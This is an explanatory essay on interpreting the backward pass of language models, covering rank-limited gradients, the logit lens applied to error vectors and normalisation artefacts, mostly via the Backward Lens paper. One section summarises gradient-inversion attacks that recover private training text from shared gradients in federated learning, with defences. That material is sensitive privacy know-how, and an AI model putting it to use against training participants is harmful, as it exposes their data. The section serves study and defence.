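# Reading the gradients of language models: what the backward pass shows about learning

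## What the forward and backward passes compute

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. Its output depends on its weights, the numbers in its matrices, which training adjusts in small steps. Each step requires a forward pass and a backward pass. The forward pass computes the probabilities from the text. The backward pass starts from the error in those probabilities and works back through the network to compute the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how fast the error would change as that weight increased.

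Interpretability researchers try to work out what language models do internally, and they have mostly studied the forward pass. They record the vectors a model computes while it processes text, then try to turn them into something a person can read. The backward pass also produces vectors, and Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024) translated these into words in *Backward Lens*. As far as they could tell, nobody had done this for a language model before. In one example, they edited a model so that it continues the prompt "Lionel Messi plays for" with "Paris".

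### From the prompt to the probabilities

The model first splits the prompt into tokens. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 and interpretability researchers still often use, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Suppose that "Lionel Messi plays for" takes four tokens, although an unusual name can take several. The model looks up a vector for each token in an embedding matrix and adds information about the token's position. In the largest GPT-2, each vector has 1,600 entries.

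The four vectors then pass through a stack of blocks, 48 of them in that model. Each block computes something from the current vectors and adds the result to them. The running vector at a position is the residual stream, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write its state after layer ℓ as a plain sum:

h_ℓ = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + (Attn_2 + MLP_2) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

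Here h_0 is the embedding, and Attn and MLP are the outputs of the two parts of each block. Like most such formulas, this one leaves out the normalisation steps that rescale the vector. No layer overwrites the stream, so a later layer can cancel an earlier contribution only by adding its opposite.

Attention moves information between positions. It has several heads working in parallel, and each uses learned matrices to compute three shorter vectors at every position, called a query, a key and a value. At "for", a head computes four attention scores by taking the dot product of the query there with the keys at "Lionel", "Messi", "plays" and "for" itself, then dividing each result by the square root of the number of entries in each key. A softmax turns these scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to one. The head uses the weights to compute a weighted sum of the four values,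 multiplies it by an output matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at "for". A mask blocks attention to later positions, so no information flows from "Messi" back to "Lionel" in the forward pass.

The MLP layer, by contrast, works on each position separately:

MLP(x) = f(x · FF1) · FF2

The first matrix, FF1, expands the vector, typically to four times its length (from 1,600 to 6,400 entries in the largest GPT-2). The nonlinearity f acts on each entry separately, and FF2 returns the vector to its original length. One can picture each intermediate entry, or neuron, as a small memory cell. Its column of FF1, the key, determines which inputs activate it, and its row of FF2, the value, determines what it adds to the stream. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, describe this as a common way to think about the layer, though many newer models use a gated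 variant with a third matrix. Katz and colleagues concentrate on MLP layers because many earlier studies place a model's factual knowledge there.

After the last block, the model normalises the vector at "for" and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U. This matrix has one row w_k for each token k in the vocabulary, and the dot product of the normalised vector with w_k is that token's score, or logit. A softmax over all 50,257 logits gives the probabilities p(k). The vectors that the model computes during this forward pass are called activations.

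### From the loss back to the weights

Training needs a number for how wrong the prediction was. Take some token t as the target, say "Paris". The usual loss is

L = −log p(t)

If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. At 0.5 it is about 0.7, and it approaches zero as the probability approaches one. The loss does not depend on whether the target is true. In ordinary training, the target at each position is the next token in the text. When Katz and colleagues edit a model on a single prompt, they choose the target themselves and compute the loss only from the prediction at the last position.

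To lower the loss, one needs its derivative with respect to every weight. Nudging the weights one at a time and rerunning the model would take a forward pass for each of them. Backpropagation gets all the derivatives from a single reverse pass, by applying the chain rule layer by layer. It begins at the logits, where the derivative is simply p(k) for each token, less one for the target. From there on, every step has the same problem to solve. Suppose that a layer computed z = xW on the forward pass, and that the derivative of the loss with respect to its output is already known:

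δ = ∂L/∂z

This δ is the error vector of the layer at that position. A change in x reaches the loss only through z, and it reaches z only through W, so

∂L/∂x = δ · Wᵀ

Since x was the output of the previous step, this new vector is that step's error vector, and the calculation can continue. At a nonlinearity, the procedure multiplies each entry by the slope of f at the corresponding input from the forward pass, which is why the computer has to keep the activations in memory. Where a block added its output to the residual stream, one copy of the error vector passes down unchanged, another goes back through the block, and the procedure adds the two results below the block.

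An error vector has one entry for each entry of the layer's output, giving the rate at which the loss changes as that output entry changes. If an error entry is 0.3, raising the corresponding output entry by 0.01 would raise the loss by about 0.003. Katz and colleagues call the error vector a vector-Jacobian product (VJP) and compare it to a hidden state of the backward pass. Every layer has an error vector at every position, including positions whose own predictions were not part of the loss. If an attention head at "for" used the value at "Messi", the error signal passes back through that head from "for" to "Messi".

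The derivatives for the weight matrix W itself, its weight gradient, follow from the layer's inputs and error vectors. The update is then

W ← W − η · ∂L/∂W

where the learning rate η is a small positive number. The gradient points towards higher loss, and the minus sign turns the step around. For a small enough η the loss falls by roughly η times the squared length of the gradient. Katz and colleagues write the same rule with a plus sign and a negative η, which is worth knowing when comparing their statements with anyone else's. Error vectors have the same orientation as gradients, so the direction that would help the target is −δ.

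This is the simplest form of training, a single step on one example. Practical training runs average the gradient over many examples, and most use optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the gradient before applying it. Katz and colleagues leave out both the averaging and the rescaling.

### Turning a vector into words

A list of 1,600 numbers is not readable as it stands. The standard trick for activations comes from a blogger who writes under the name nostalgebraist and who described it in *interpreting GPT* (2020). The model already owns a dictionary between vectors and tokens, the unembedding matrix, and normally uses it only at the very end. The logit lens applies it to a vector from the middle of the network:

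LL(x) = softmax(norm(x) · W_Uᵀ)

where norm is the model's final normalisation. The result is a probability for every token, and the readout is the list of tokens in that order. In GPT-2 the readouts tend to move from loose guesses of the right word class to better ones, and they often come close to the final prediction well before the last layer. After "model with 175", for instance, an intermediate layer gives "million", and the last layers settle on a comma (the text went on with "billion").

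It is not obvious why the lens works, since a network could rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute the same output, and the lens would then return noise. *interpreting GPT* attributes its success to two things: each layer adds to its input, which makes it easy to keep the vector in the same coordinates, and the usual penalty on large weights favours many small changes over a few big ones.

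The explanation covers the early layers less well. Readouts there are sometimes naive guesses and sometimes nonsense, such as the name "Garland" where nothing in the text suggested it. In one passage, the phrase "when people say plasma" occurs and then begins again. GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the lens showed the word only in the very last layers. The model must have kept some trace of it until then, in a form the lens does not pick up at that position. So a word's absence from a readout is weak evidence that the information is absent.

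Later methods try to correct the mismatch between layers. The tuned lens learns a separate linear correction for each layer to bring that layer's readout as close as possible to the model's final prediction. The Jacobian lens uses averaged derivatives to carry the vector to the last layer. Barez and colleagues object that a correction fitted to the final prediction may hide the intermediate steps. They also stress that both the logit lens and the tuned lens show what can be recovered from a vector, which may not be what the model goes on to use. Katz and colleagues used the plain logit lens, despite its weakness in early layers, because the learned versions need separate training.

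### What an activation shows and what a gradient shows

Activations show what the model has computed for a text, and gradients show which small changes would make a particular target more likely. For the prompt "Lionel Messi plays for", changing the target from "Paris" to "Barcelona" changes the error vectors and the weight gradients but leaves every activation the same. A gradient is therefore defined only for a prompt together with a target or, more generally, a loss.

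A gradient measures how far the model's prediction falls short of the target. Suppose the target is "Paris" and the model already gives it a probability of 0.999. The derivative at the logits is then close to zero for every token, and because each backward step is linear in the error vector, the gradients computed from it tend to be small too, even though the activations may strongly represent Paris. A large gradient at some layer is therefore poor evidence that the layer stores the fact. It shows that the present weights fall short of the target and that changing this layer would help, at least for changes small enough that the linear approximation holds.

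Most interpretability work that uses gradients reduces them to scores. A saliency map shows the size of an output's derivative with respect to each pixel or input token, as a measure of how much that part of the input mattered. Attribution patching scores internal components. It approximates activation patching, in which researchers copy a component's activation from a run on an altered prompt into the original run and measure how the output changes. Activation patching requires one forward pass per component. Attribution patching instead estimates the change as (a_clean − a_altered) · ∂M/∂a, where a is the activation and M the measure of the output, and can score every connection in the model with two forward passes and one backward pass. The estimate is less accurate, and *Beyond Patching* (2026) explains that it is too small where the output measure is locally flat, even for a connection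 that matters. A widely used remedy averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses that version to score all components at once, and also describes relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a different backward signal. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) tests whether known errors in some estimates can be used to improve the rest. For now, such scores serve as a fast first screen. Zhang and colleagues call them a local proxy that needs checking by intervention, and Barez and colleagues point to saliency maps that highlight inputs to which the model is insensitive.

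A score of this kind reduces a vector to one number and discards its direction. Reading a gradient means keeping the direction and trying to interpret it. In the largest GPT-2, error vectors on the residual stream have 1,600 entries, the same as the activations there, so the logit lens can be applied to them unchanged, though the resulting words may not mean anything. Weight gradients are harder to read. The gradient of a single MLP matrix has 1,600 times 6,400 entries, a little over ten million, and Katz and colleagues call it prohibitive to inspect every row and column. They did not have to, because the gradient from a four-token prompt contains far fewer than ten million independent numbers.

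## Why the gradient of one prompt is a short sum of vector pairs

Take a layer that computes z = xW for a single token. Entry b of its output is

z_b = Σ_a x_a · W_ab

The weight W_ab affects the loss only through z_b, and it affects z_b in proportion to x_a. Its derivative is therefore

∂L/∂W_ab = x_a · δ_b

For a single token, each weight's derivative is one entry of the input x times one entry of the error vector δ. The gradient of the whole matrix is therefore xᵀδ, the outer product of x and δ. Row a of the gradient is δ multiplied by x_a, and column b is x multiplied by δ_b. Since every row is a multiple of δ, the gradient's rank (the number of independent directions needed to build it) is one however large the matrix is, or zero if x or δ is zero.

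A prompt has n tokens, and all of them pass through the same W. Changing a weight changes the output at every position, so the contributions add up:

∂L/∂W = x_1ᵀδ_1 + x_2ᵀδ_2 + … + x_nᵀδ_n

Katz and colleagues prove as a lemma that a sum of n rank-one matrices has rank at most n. Earlier researchers had noticed that a single input produces a low-rank gradient, but had not predicted the rank for a sequence of tokens. *Low-Rank Learning by Design* (2024) gives a slightly tighter general bound. The gradient's rank cannot exceed the number of independent inputs or the number of independent error vectors, whichever is smaller.

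Here is a case with two tokens and a three-by-three matrix:

x_1 = (1, 0, 2), δ_1 = (1, −1, 0)

x_2 = (0, 1, 1), δ_2 = (2, 0, 1)

Token 1 contributes the rows (1, −1, 0), (0, 0, 0) and (2, −2, 0). Token 2 contributes (0, 0, 0), (2, 0, 1) and (2, 0, 1). The gradient is their sum:

(1, −1, 0)

(2, 0, 1)

(4, −2, 1)

The bottom row is twice the top row plus the middle row, so the rank is 2. For a matrix this small, the pairs contain more numbers than the matrix itself, twelve compared with nine. For a four-token prompt and an MLP matrix of the largest GPT-2, the pairs contain 4 × (1,600 + 6,400) = 32,000 numbers, while the matrix has 10.24 million.

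Different sets of pairs can add up to the same gradient. The vector (1, 1, 3) paired with (1, −1, 0), plus (0, 1, 1) paired with (1, 1, 1), gives the same matrix. This ambiguity matters to someone who receives only the gradient, but researchers who run the model themselves can ignore it because they can record every x and δ as the two passes compute them.

### The rank in real models

In the last MLP layer, the gradient is the single product x_nᵀδ_n, so its rank is one. The loss here comes only from the last position, "for" in the Messi prompt, and the error can reach earlier positions only through attention. The last MLP layer is followed only by the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix, which treat each position separately, so the error vectors for "Lionel", "Messi" and "plays" are exactly zero. One block earlier, the error has already passed back through the last block's attention,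 and the rank can reach n. The last layer is an exception only because of this choice of loss. In ordinary training every position has its own target, so every position has an error vector in the last layer too.

To check the lemma, Katz and colleagues sampled 100 prompts from CounterFact, a dataset that pairs factual prompts with false new answers. They ran one backward pass per prompt on GPT-2 models and Meta's Llama2-7B, without batching or Adam rescaling, which would change the rank. Outside the last layer, the rank of FF1's gradient equalled the prompt's length more than 98.5% of the time. Once in a few dozen examples, it was one or two lower, which means some inputs or error vectors were linearly dependent. They rule out repeated tokens as the cause because the same token at two positions carries different positional information and so gives a different x.

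The measurement mostly confirms the algebra, since a handful of vectors with hundreds or thousands of entries each will almost always be linearly independent unless something constrains them. Each independent direction adds one to the rank, however small it is. Most of the error vectors in these experiments had a length close to zero, so nearly all the effect of a rank-six gradient may come from one or two pairs.

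### Which half of a pair can be read as words

Katz and colleagues work through an example in GPT2-medium, whose residual stream has 1,024 entries and whose MLP layers have 4,096 neurons each. Reading the gradient of one MLP matrix neuron by neuron would mean applying the logit lens 4,096 times and interpreting 4,096 lists of tokens. But the prompt "Lionel Messi plays for" has only six tokens, three of them for "Lionel", so the same gradient is a sum of six vector pairs, one for each token.

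The logit lens works only on vectors as wide as the residual stream, and each pair contains one such vector. FF1 maps 1,024 entries to 4,096, so we can read its inputs x but not its error vectors δ. FF2 maps 4,096 entries back to 1,024, so we can read its error vectors instead.

The unreadable half still has a use, because it determines how much of each readable vector goes to each neuron. If [j] picks out entry j of a vector, the gradients for neuron j are

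FF1: δ_1[j] · x_1 + … + δ_n[j] · x_n

FF2: x_1[j] · δ_1 + … + x_n[j] · δ_n

where each line uses the inputs and error vectors of its own matrix. For FF2, x_i[j] is the activation of neuron j at token i. A neuron that was inactive throughout the prompt therefore gets no gradient in FF2, however large the error.

The words one gets from FF1 are easy to misread because its readable vectors are ordinary activations, which do not depend on the target. The target affects only the coefficients δ_i[j] there. Words that come from the target can appear only on the FF2 side, where "Paris" shows up in the error vectors.

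Katz and colleagues tested whether six vectors can stand in for the gradients of 4,096 neurons at layer 14 of GPT2-medium. The model continues the prompt with "Barcelona", and they edited it towards "Paris". They compared each neuron's gradient with each of the six vectors by computing their cosine similarity and counting how many of the top 100 tokens their readouts shared. In FF2, the largest neuron gradients almost exactly matched the error vector at "for", up to a change of sign, and their readouts had "Paris" at one end of the ranking.

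The smallest gradients in FF2 decoded to a comma, "the" and "and". The lens returns the same tokens for a vector of zeros, because GPT-2's final normalisation adds a fixed offset to any input. These neurons hardly change in the update, and their tokens don't reflect the edit.

The result for FF1 is more mixed. The input at "Messi" reads as "Jr", "Junior" and "Sr", the one at "plays" as "football", "golf" and "alongside", and the one at "for" as "Team", "team" and "a". One of the neurons with the largest gradients reads as "Football", "Jr" and "Team", which looks like a blend of all three inputs. The pairs suggest that this is because several positions contributed to the same sum. Someone who saw only that neuron might instead look for a concept that unites the words.

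The comparison shows which of the six vectors dominate, though only for one prompt and one layer of one model. It could not have contradicted the decomposition, because every neuron's gradient has to be a combination of those vectors.

The pairs also save computation in methods that use gradients without interpreting them. *AlphaToken* (2026) scores training tokens partly by how well their gradients align with those of validation tokens. It doesn't need to build the gradient matrices, because the inner product of two outer products is (x · x′)(δ · δ′), the product of two dot products.

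### Recovering the prompt from its gradient

If a gradient consists of a model's inputs, anyone who sees the gradient may be able to work out the text. This is a practical worry in federated learning, where several parties, such as hospitals, train a model together without sharing their documents. They send only gradients to a central server, assuming that these reveal little.

Someone who sees only the sum, and not the pairs, can still narrow down the inputs. In the three-by-three example, every column (a, b, c) of the gradient satisfies c = 2a + b, and so do both inputs, (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 1). The vector (1, 1, 1) does not, so it was not an input. The test works as long as the error vectors are independent and the text has fewer tokens than an input vector has entries. A vector that was never an input, such as (1, 1, 3), can also pass. But a model has a finite list of token embeddings,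 and a wrong one is very unlikely to satisfy the constraints by chance.

*DAGER* (Petrov, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2024) uses this test in an attack that recovers text from gradients. The attack uses the gradients of attention's query matrices, which have the same form as those of the MLP layers. It recovered whole batches of sentences almost word for word from the gradients of the smallest GPT-2, whose vectors have 768 entries, and of Llama2-7B, whose vectors have 4,096.

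The attack failed when a batch contained too much text. With film reviews on GPT-2, the overlap between the recovered and original words fell from 98% for a batch of 32 reviews to under 3% for 64. On Llama2-7B, it was still 99.7% for 128 reviews. Once there are as many tokens as entries in a vector, the inputs can span the whole space, in which case every candidate passes the test. A wider model has longer vectors, so this attack can recover more text from it.

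That limit does not hold for every matrix. The input to the embedding matrix is in effect a vector with a single 1 at the token's index, so the outer product has only one non-zero row. If a model has separate embedding and unembedding matrices, the non-zero rows of the embedding gradient correspond to the tokens in the batch, however many there are. GPT-2 uses one matrix for both, so the error from the output softmax makes almost every row non-zero.

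Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026) start from such a list of tokens in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*. Their attacker is another participant in the training, who sees only an average over everyone's gradients. After finding a sentence whose gradient fits the average, the attacker subtracts that gradient and searches what remains. The researchers recovered up to 80.2% of the sentences exactly from averages covering up to four times as many tokens as the model's width. Recovery fell towards zero as they added more text. The method is fully effective only on models whose blocks run attention and the MLP layer side by side.

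They also ran *DAGER* in this setting, and it recovered no sentence exactly, even with fewer tokens than the width, which is far worse than its original results. In *TIGER*, Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026) attacked single clients on Google's Gemma-3-4B and still found *DAGER* a strong baseline when nobody had tampered with the gradients. Success rates in this field evidently depend a great deal on the set-up.

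The results on defences are just as uneven, so the failure of one attack under noise is poor evidence that the text is safe from other attacks. When Shrikanth and colleagues added random noise to the gradients, their own attack recovered nothing at any noise level they tried, while clipping, which caps the size of a gradient, made no difference. Kalikman and colleagues designed their attack to tolerate noise by replacing the pass-or-fail test with a distance that an optimiser can shrink gradually. It kept the word overlap above 70% at noise levels where *DAGER* recovered almost nothing, but it assumes that the attacker knows how many texts there are and how long each one is. *FedSpy-LLM* (2026) reports that clipping and noise weakened every attack it tested but left a substantial part of the text recoverable. Its experiments used only low noise, because more would have damaged the model's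 accuracy.

It is unclear how much of this carries over to real deployments. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) warns of a gap between controlled demonstrations and practical risk, and notes that some other attacks on federated learning were much less effective when researchers retested them under realistic conditions. In *SOMP*, Li and Li (2026) recommend differential privacy, which adds noise calibrated to give a formal guarantee, and secure aggregation, which lets the server see only the total of all parties' gradients. Shrikanth and colleagues recovered sentences from an average, so they advise against treating aggregation alone as a guarantee of privacy.

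## Reading the error vector as words

Reading a gradient of FF2 as words means reading its error vectors. When the loss comes from a single prediction, these vectors all derive from one vector at the top of the model, at the last position of the prompt. That vector has a simple formula, so we can work out in advance which words its readout should contain.

### The first error vector

Write z_k for the logit of token k and p_k for its probability. The softmax sets p_t to exp(z_t) divided by the sum of exp(z_k) over all tokens, so the loss −log p_t becomes

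L = −z_t + log Σ_k exp(z_k)

Raising z_k increases the second term at the rate exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z), which is p_k again. For the target, the first term contributes −1 as well. The derivative is therefore

∂L/∂z_k = p_k − [k = t]

where [k = t] is 1 for the target and 0 for every other token. As a vector, this is p − e_t, where e_t has a 1 at the target and zeros elsewhere.

*Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (2026) sets out the next step. Each logit is the dot product of w_k with the final vector, so the chain rule multiplies each derivative by w_k and adds up the results:

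δ = Σ_k (p_k − [k = t]) · w_k

The target's row of the unembedding matrix has the negative weight p_t − 1, and every other row has the positive weight p_k. Because the probabilities sum to one, the weights sum to zero, and the formula can take another form:

δ = (1 − p_t) · (w̄ − w_t)

Here w̄ is the average of all the other tokens' rows, weighted by the probabilities the model gave those tokens. The error vector thus points from the target's row towards w̄, and it shrinks as the target's probability approaches one.

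Katz and colleagues describe this vector as dominated by the target's embedding. That is right in that no other token can have a larger weight. But if the model gives "Barcelona" a probability of 0.99, "Barcelona" has almost as much weight as "Paris", with the opposite sign.

Take a vocabulary of four tokens whose rows have two entries each, with "Paris" as the target:

| Token | Row w_k | Probability | Weight in δ | Score δ · w_k |
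|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | (1, 0) | 0.1 | −0.9 | −0.92 |
| France | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.28 |
| Barcelona | (0, 1) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.76 |
| music | (−1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.92 |

(The probabilities are round numbers for easy arithmetic. To produce exactly these, the model would also need a fixed offset for each logit, which does not affect the derivative.)

The error vector is

δ = −0.9 · (1, 0) + 0.1 · (0.8, 0.6) + 0.7 · (0, 1) + 0.1 · (−1, 0) = (−0.92, 0.76)

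The last column of the table shows the scores the logit lens would give δ without normalisation. From top to bottom, the readout is "music", "Barcelona", "France", and finally the target, "Paris".

### Which end of the list to read

Gradient descent subtracts the gradient. If we could move the final vector itself by −ηδ, the logit of token k would change by −η times its score in the readout. The update would therefore raise the logits of tokens with negative scores, at the bottom of the readout, and lower those of tokens with positive scores, at the top. Activations are read from the top of the list, but reading an error vector that way mistakes what the update removes for what it adds.

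With η = 0.5, the probability of "Paris" in the example rises from 0.10 to 0.19 and that of "Barcelona" falls from 0.70 to 0.59. "France" rises from 0.10 to 0.14 and "music" falls from 0.10 to 0.08.

"France" rises even though its weight in δ is positive, which by itself would push it down, because its row is so similar to that of "Paris". "Music" tops the readout, although the model gave it a probability of only 0.1, because its row points directly away from that of "Paris". The top of the list can therefore contain tokens that the model expected, or tokens that are there only because their rows point away from the target's.

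The target also doesn't have to rank last. If the vocabulary also contained a token with the row (2, 0) and a negligible probability, that token would score −1.84 and rank below "Paris". Katz and colleagues expect the target to rank last only if the token vectors are broadly alike, which they assume.

*Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) makes practical use of the same push in a model that takes images as well as text. An extra loss moves the vectors of image patches towards the row of the object's name, and the logit lens can then show where the object is in the picture.

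The example also shows that the readout does not recover the weights that went into δ. The weights were −0.9, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.1, but the scores are −0.92, −0.28, 0.76 and 0.92. Some loss of this kind is unavoidable in a real model, because p − e_t has one entry per vocabulary token, far more than the error vector has, so very different errors at the logits can produce the same error vector. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) reports that the step back through the unembedding matrix destroys 95–99% of the length of the logit gradient.

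Godey and Artzi also argue that this compression makes training harder, but this is disputed. In *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, Murugan (2026) removed some directions from the gradient sent into the rest of the model, leaving the logits and the unembedding matrix's own update unchanged. The experiments did not establish that the ordinary compression does harm. Murugan points out that the part of the error that doesn't reach the rest of the model still trains the unembedding matrix. *From Projection to Prediction* (2025) derives the gradient of row w_k as (p_k − [k = t]) times the final vector, so no row's error is lost in that matrix's update.

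### What normalisation changes

The formula gives the error just after the final normalisation. To reach the residual stream, the error must also pass back through the normalisation, a step that *Understanding and Improving Layer Normalization* (2019) derives for the standard version, LayerNorm. This step divides the error by σ, the standard deviation of the stream's entries, and removes the error's mean and its component along the normalised vector. It removes that component because the forward pass rescales every vector to a standard length, so making the stream longer cannot change the loss.

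Most newer models use RMSNorm, a simpler variant that doesn't subtract the mean, but the order of the steps is the same. *Forward Pass Domain Adaptation (Without Cross-Layer Backpropagation)* (2026) computes softmax(z) minus the target, multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix, and then applies the derivative of the final normalisation.

Katz and colleagues leave normalisation out of their derivation for simplicity. They ran their experiments on complete models, so the error vectors they measured include the effects of normalisation and can deviate somewhat from the formula.

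### What the readouts contain

At the last position, the residual stream passes a copy of the first error vector down to every block, and each block adds its own contribution. "Paris" should therefore appear at the bottom of the readout there in many layers, which limits how much one learns from finding it. Earlier positions get only what attention passes back through its matrices, so it is less obvious that their error vectors should be readable.

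Katz and colleagues edited the smallest GPT-2 to continue "Obama grew up in" with "Paris", and tabulated the least probable token for every layer and position. Across most layers it was "Paris". Some other cells contained related words such as "Macron", the name of the French president. In the top layers, the only sizable error vectors read as "Paris". Some readings in the lower layers were hard to explain, as readings of activations often are.

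For "Lionel Messi plays for" in GPT2-medium, also with the target "Paris", they give both the lengths and the readouts of the error vectors at layer 14 of 24:

| Position | Length of the error vector | Bottom of the readout |
|---|---|---|
| L | 0.029 | Paris, Paris, ienne |
| ion | 0.035 | France, ée, É |
| el | 0.067 | Libyan, Libya, France |
| Messi | 0.165 | vu, igmat, tain |
| plays | 0.026 | Paris, hotels, Merit |
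| for | 0.165 | Paris, Paris, Copenhagen |

"Paris" can appear twice because GPT-2 has separate tokens for a word with and without a space before it. Five of the six positions have "Paris" or "France" near the bottom. The exception is "Messi", whose error vector reads as illegible fragments of words. It is as long as the error vector at "for", and these two are the largest at this layer.

The top of the list is also less clear. At "for", the top token was "ceremonial" rather than the model's own answer, "Barcelona". As with "music" in the small example, a token may rank high because its row points away from the target, but Katz and colleagues do not test whether that happened here.

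The same edit gives a much cleaner result in Llama2-7B, which has 32 layers. At "for", "Barcelona" is at the top from about layer 18 up. "Argentina", the model's second most probable answer, joins it in the last layers shown. Both fit the formula, in which a token's weight is its probability. "Paris" is second from the bottom from about layer 16 up, just above an empty token that Katz and colleagues do not explain. At the last piece of Messi's name, "France" appears at the bottom in several middle layers.

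They also edited GPT2-xl, the largest GPT-2, to continue "Pikachu is a type of" with "music". At "of", the bottom token is "music" in every layer shown from 12 to 46. The top token changes with depth, from "dragons", "Horses" and "mammals" in some of the layers between 14 and 22 to "Pokémon" near the top of the model. All of these could follow "a type of", and the update reduces them in favour of "music".

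Some cells in that table don't fit the pattern. At "ik", the second piece of "Pikachu", "music" is the top token in layers 38 to 42, so by the sign rule the update would remove it there. Another edit was meant to change Llama2-7B's completion of "Eddy Cue is employed by" from "Apple" to "BBC". In that edit, "BBC" was only third from the bottom at the last position, although it ranked last at some earlier positions.

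These tables show individual examples. Katz and colleagues tested the pattern more broadly by recording where the target ranked in each error vector's readout for their 100 CounterFact prompts. In GPT2-xl, the target consistently ranked among the least probable tokens at the last position. It generally did at the other positions too, though less clearly in the first and last layers. In GPT2-medium and Llama2-7B, the last position gave the same result except in the first few layers.

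They repeated the measurement for each model's original answer. In the later layers, the original answer ranked fairly high, as the formula predicts, but not at the top. But for about 84% of the prompts, the model's answer before the edit was wrong, usually a word like "a" or "the". So this measurement mostly reflects the removal of function words, and cases like "Barcelona" are the minority. Leaving out the prompts the model got wrong did not change the FF2 results.

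### Where the error is large

Katz and colleagues also measured the lengths of the error vectors, because a short vector changes the weights little, whatever its readout. They divided each prompt into segments, such as the tokens of its subject and its last token, and averaged the lengths within each segment at each of GPT2-xl's 48 layers.

In FF2, the error was large at the subject's tokens in the early layers, with a peak at the last subject token in about the first quarter of the network. It was also large at the last token of the prompt, around the second quarter of the layers (or around the middle, according to the paper's appendix). At most other positions, the error was close to zero in every layer. FF1 showed the same pattern.

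Their individual examples are similar. When they edited GPT2-xl to continue "Ipod Nano, developed by" with "BMW", the largest errors were at the token "Pod". In the Eddy Cue example, which used Llama2-7B, the largest errors were at the end of the name, in the first few layers.

The subject matters so much, even though the loss depends only on the prediction at the end, because the error travels back through attention to the subject's tokens. There it reaches the layers that built up the information used for that prediction. Drawing on earlier work on how models recall facts, Katz and colleagues hypothesize that the changes at the last subject token edit what attention later picks up from it. They did not test this by blocking the attention path from the subject to the end.

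At the last token, the error vector is longest well below the top of the model, although the error starts at the top. If the error were only copied from layer to layer, its length would stay the same, so the increase must come from what the blocks add on the way down. Normalisation probably contributes, because each block normalises its input and the backward step divides the error by σ, which makes the same error larger where the stream's entries are small. Katz and colleagues do not separate this effect from the others.

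The size of a pair's contribution to an update is the length of the input x times the length of the error vector δ. In GPT2-xl the two lengths were unrelated, so a map of error sizes alone may exaggerate the contribution of a position where the input is small.

### Words that come from almost nothing

In the GPT2-medium table for the Messi prompt, many cells contain "VIDIA", which is apparently a piece of the company name "NVIDIA" and is unrelated to football or Paris. It appears at the bottom of the readout, so by the sign rule the update would add it.

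The word comes from the lens. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) writes LayerNorm as

LN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ) / √(s + ε) + β

where μ and s are the mean and variance of x's entries, γ is a learned scale for each entry (⊙ means entry by entry), β is a learned offset and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If x is zero, only β remains. This is the fixed offset behind the comma, "the" and "and" in the readouts of the smallest neuron gradients. In GPT2-medium, the bottom of the same list is "VIDIA", "advertisement" and "Companies", whatever the prompt or target.

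A vector that is merely short can have the same problem, because ε keeps LayerNorm from stretching it to the standard length before the lens decodes it. In the Hugging Face version of GPT-2, ε is 0.00001 by default, and the variance of a short vector can be that small or smaller. With 1,024 entries, a vector of length 0.1 has a variance of about 0.00001.

For the error vectors at layer 14, assuming that their entries average about zero, the consequences are roughly these:

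| Length of the vector | Share of the standard length after LayerNorm |
|---|---|
| 0.165 ("for") | 85% |
| 0.026 ("plays") | 25% |
| 0.001 | 1% |

At 25%, "Paris" is still at the bottom of the readout. At 1%, β determines almost the whole ranking.

The offset also makes the sign rule slightly inexact. Without β, the readout of −δ would rank the tokens in the reverse order of the readout of δ. But β keeps its sign when δ is negated, so it pushes "VIDIA" down in both readouts. One should therefore check that a token that ranks low for δ also ranks high for −δ before concluding that the update adds it.

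This kind of false reading depends on the type of normalisation. *Forward Pass Domain Adaptation (Without Cross-Layer Backpropagation)* defines RMSNorm without an offset. In a model that uses RMSNorm, such as Llama2-7B, shrinking a vector brings its logits closer together but doesn't change their order. A zero vector gives every token the same score, so it produces no meaningful ranking.

The offset also explains part of the ranking results for GPT2-xl. The earlier positions have zero error vectors in the last MLP layer, so all their curves converge there on the target's rank in the list that β produces. The apparent decline therefore does not reflect the edit's effect. Katz and colleagues attribute the weaker results in the first layers partly to short vectors as well, and partly to the lens's known weakness in those layers.

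The proposed remedy is the normalised logit lens, which rescales each error vector before applying the ordinary lens. If the new length is 1, LayerNorm brings a vector with 1,024 entries to more than 99% of the standard length, so ε has almost no effect. In the Messi example, "VIDIA" became rarer and words related to "Paris" became more common, especially in the last layers and at "ion". In the Pikachu example, "music" appeared at the bottom at several positions where the ordinary lens had returned unrelated tokens. At "ik", "music" stayed at the top in layer 42, so β cannot explain that exception.

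Rescaling does not work on a vector that is exactly zero, because it has no direction. It also makes all the other vectors look equally important. After rescaling, an error vector of length 0.001 can read as "Paris" just as clearly as one of length 0.165, even though, for inputs of equal length, it changes the weights 165 times less. A table full of "Paris" could then suggest that the update writes the word at every position, when nearly all of the change comes from one or two. Katz and colleagues guard against this by colouring each cell by the vector's original length.

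Rescaling the error vector at "Messi" should make little difference. The vector's length is 0.165, which the ordinary lens already scales to 85% of the standard length, so its fragments must have some other cause. The error at that position may be in a form that the unembedding matrix cannot translate.

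## How much of the readout is the target handed back

In most of the tables, the target fills the column for the last token, though the illegible cell at "Messi" is an exception. Finding "Paris" in the gradient at layer 14 doesn't show that the model stores "Paris" there, even if the reading is accurate, because the word may have come from somewhere else.

### Where the word comes from

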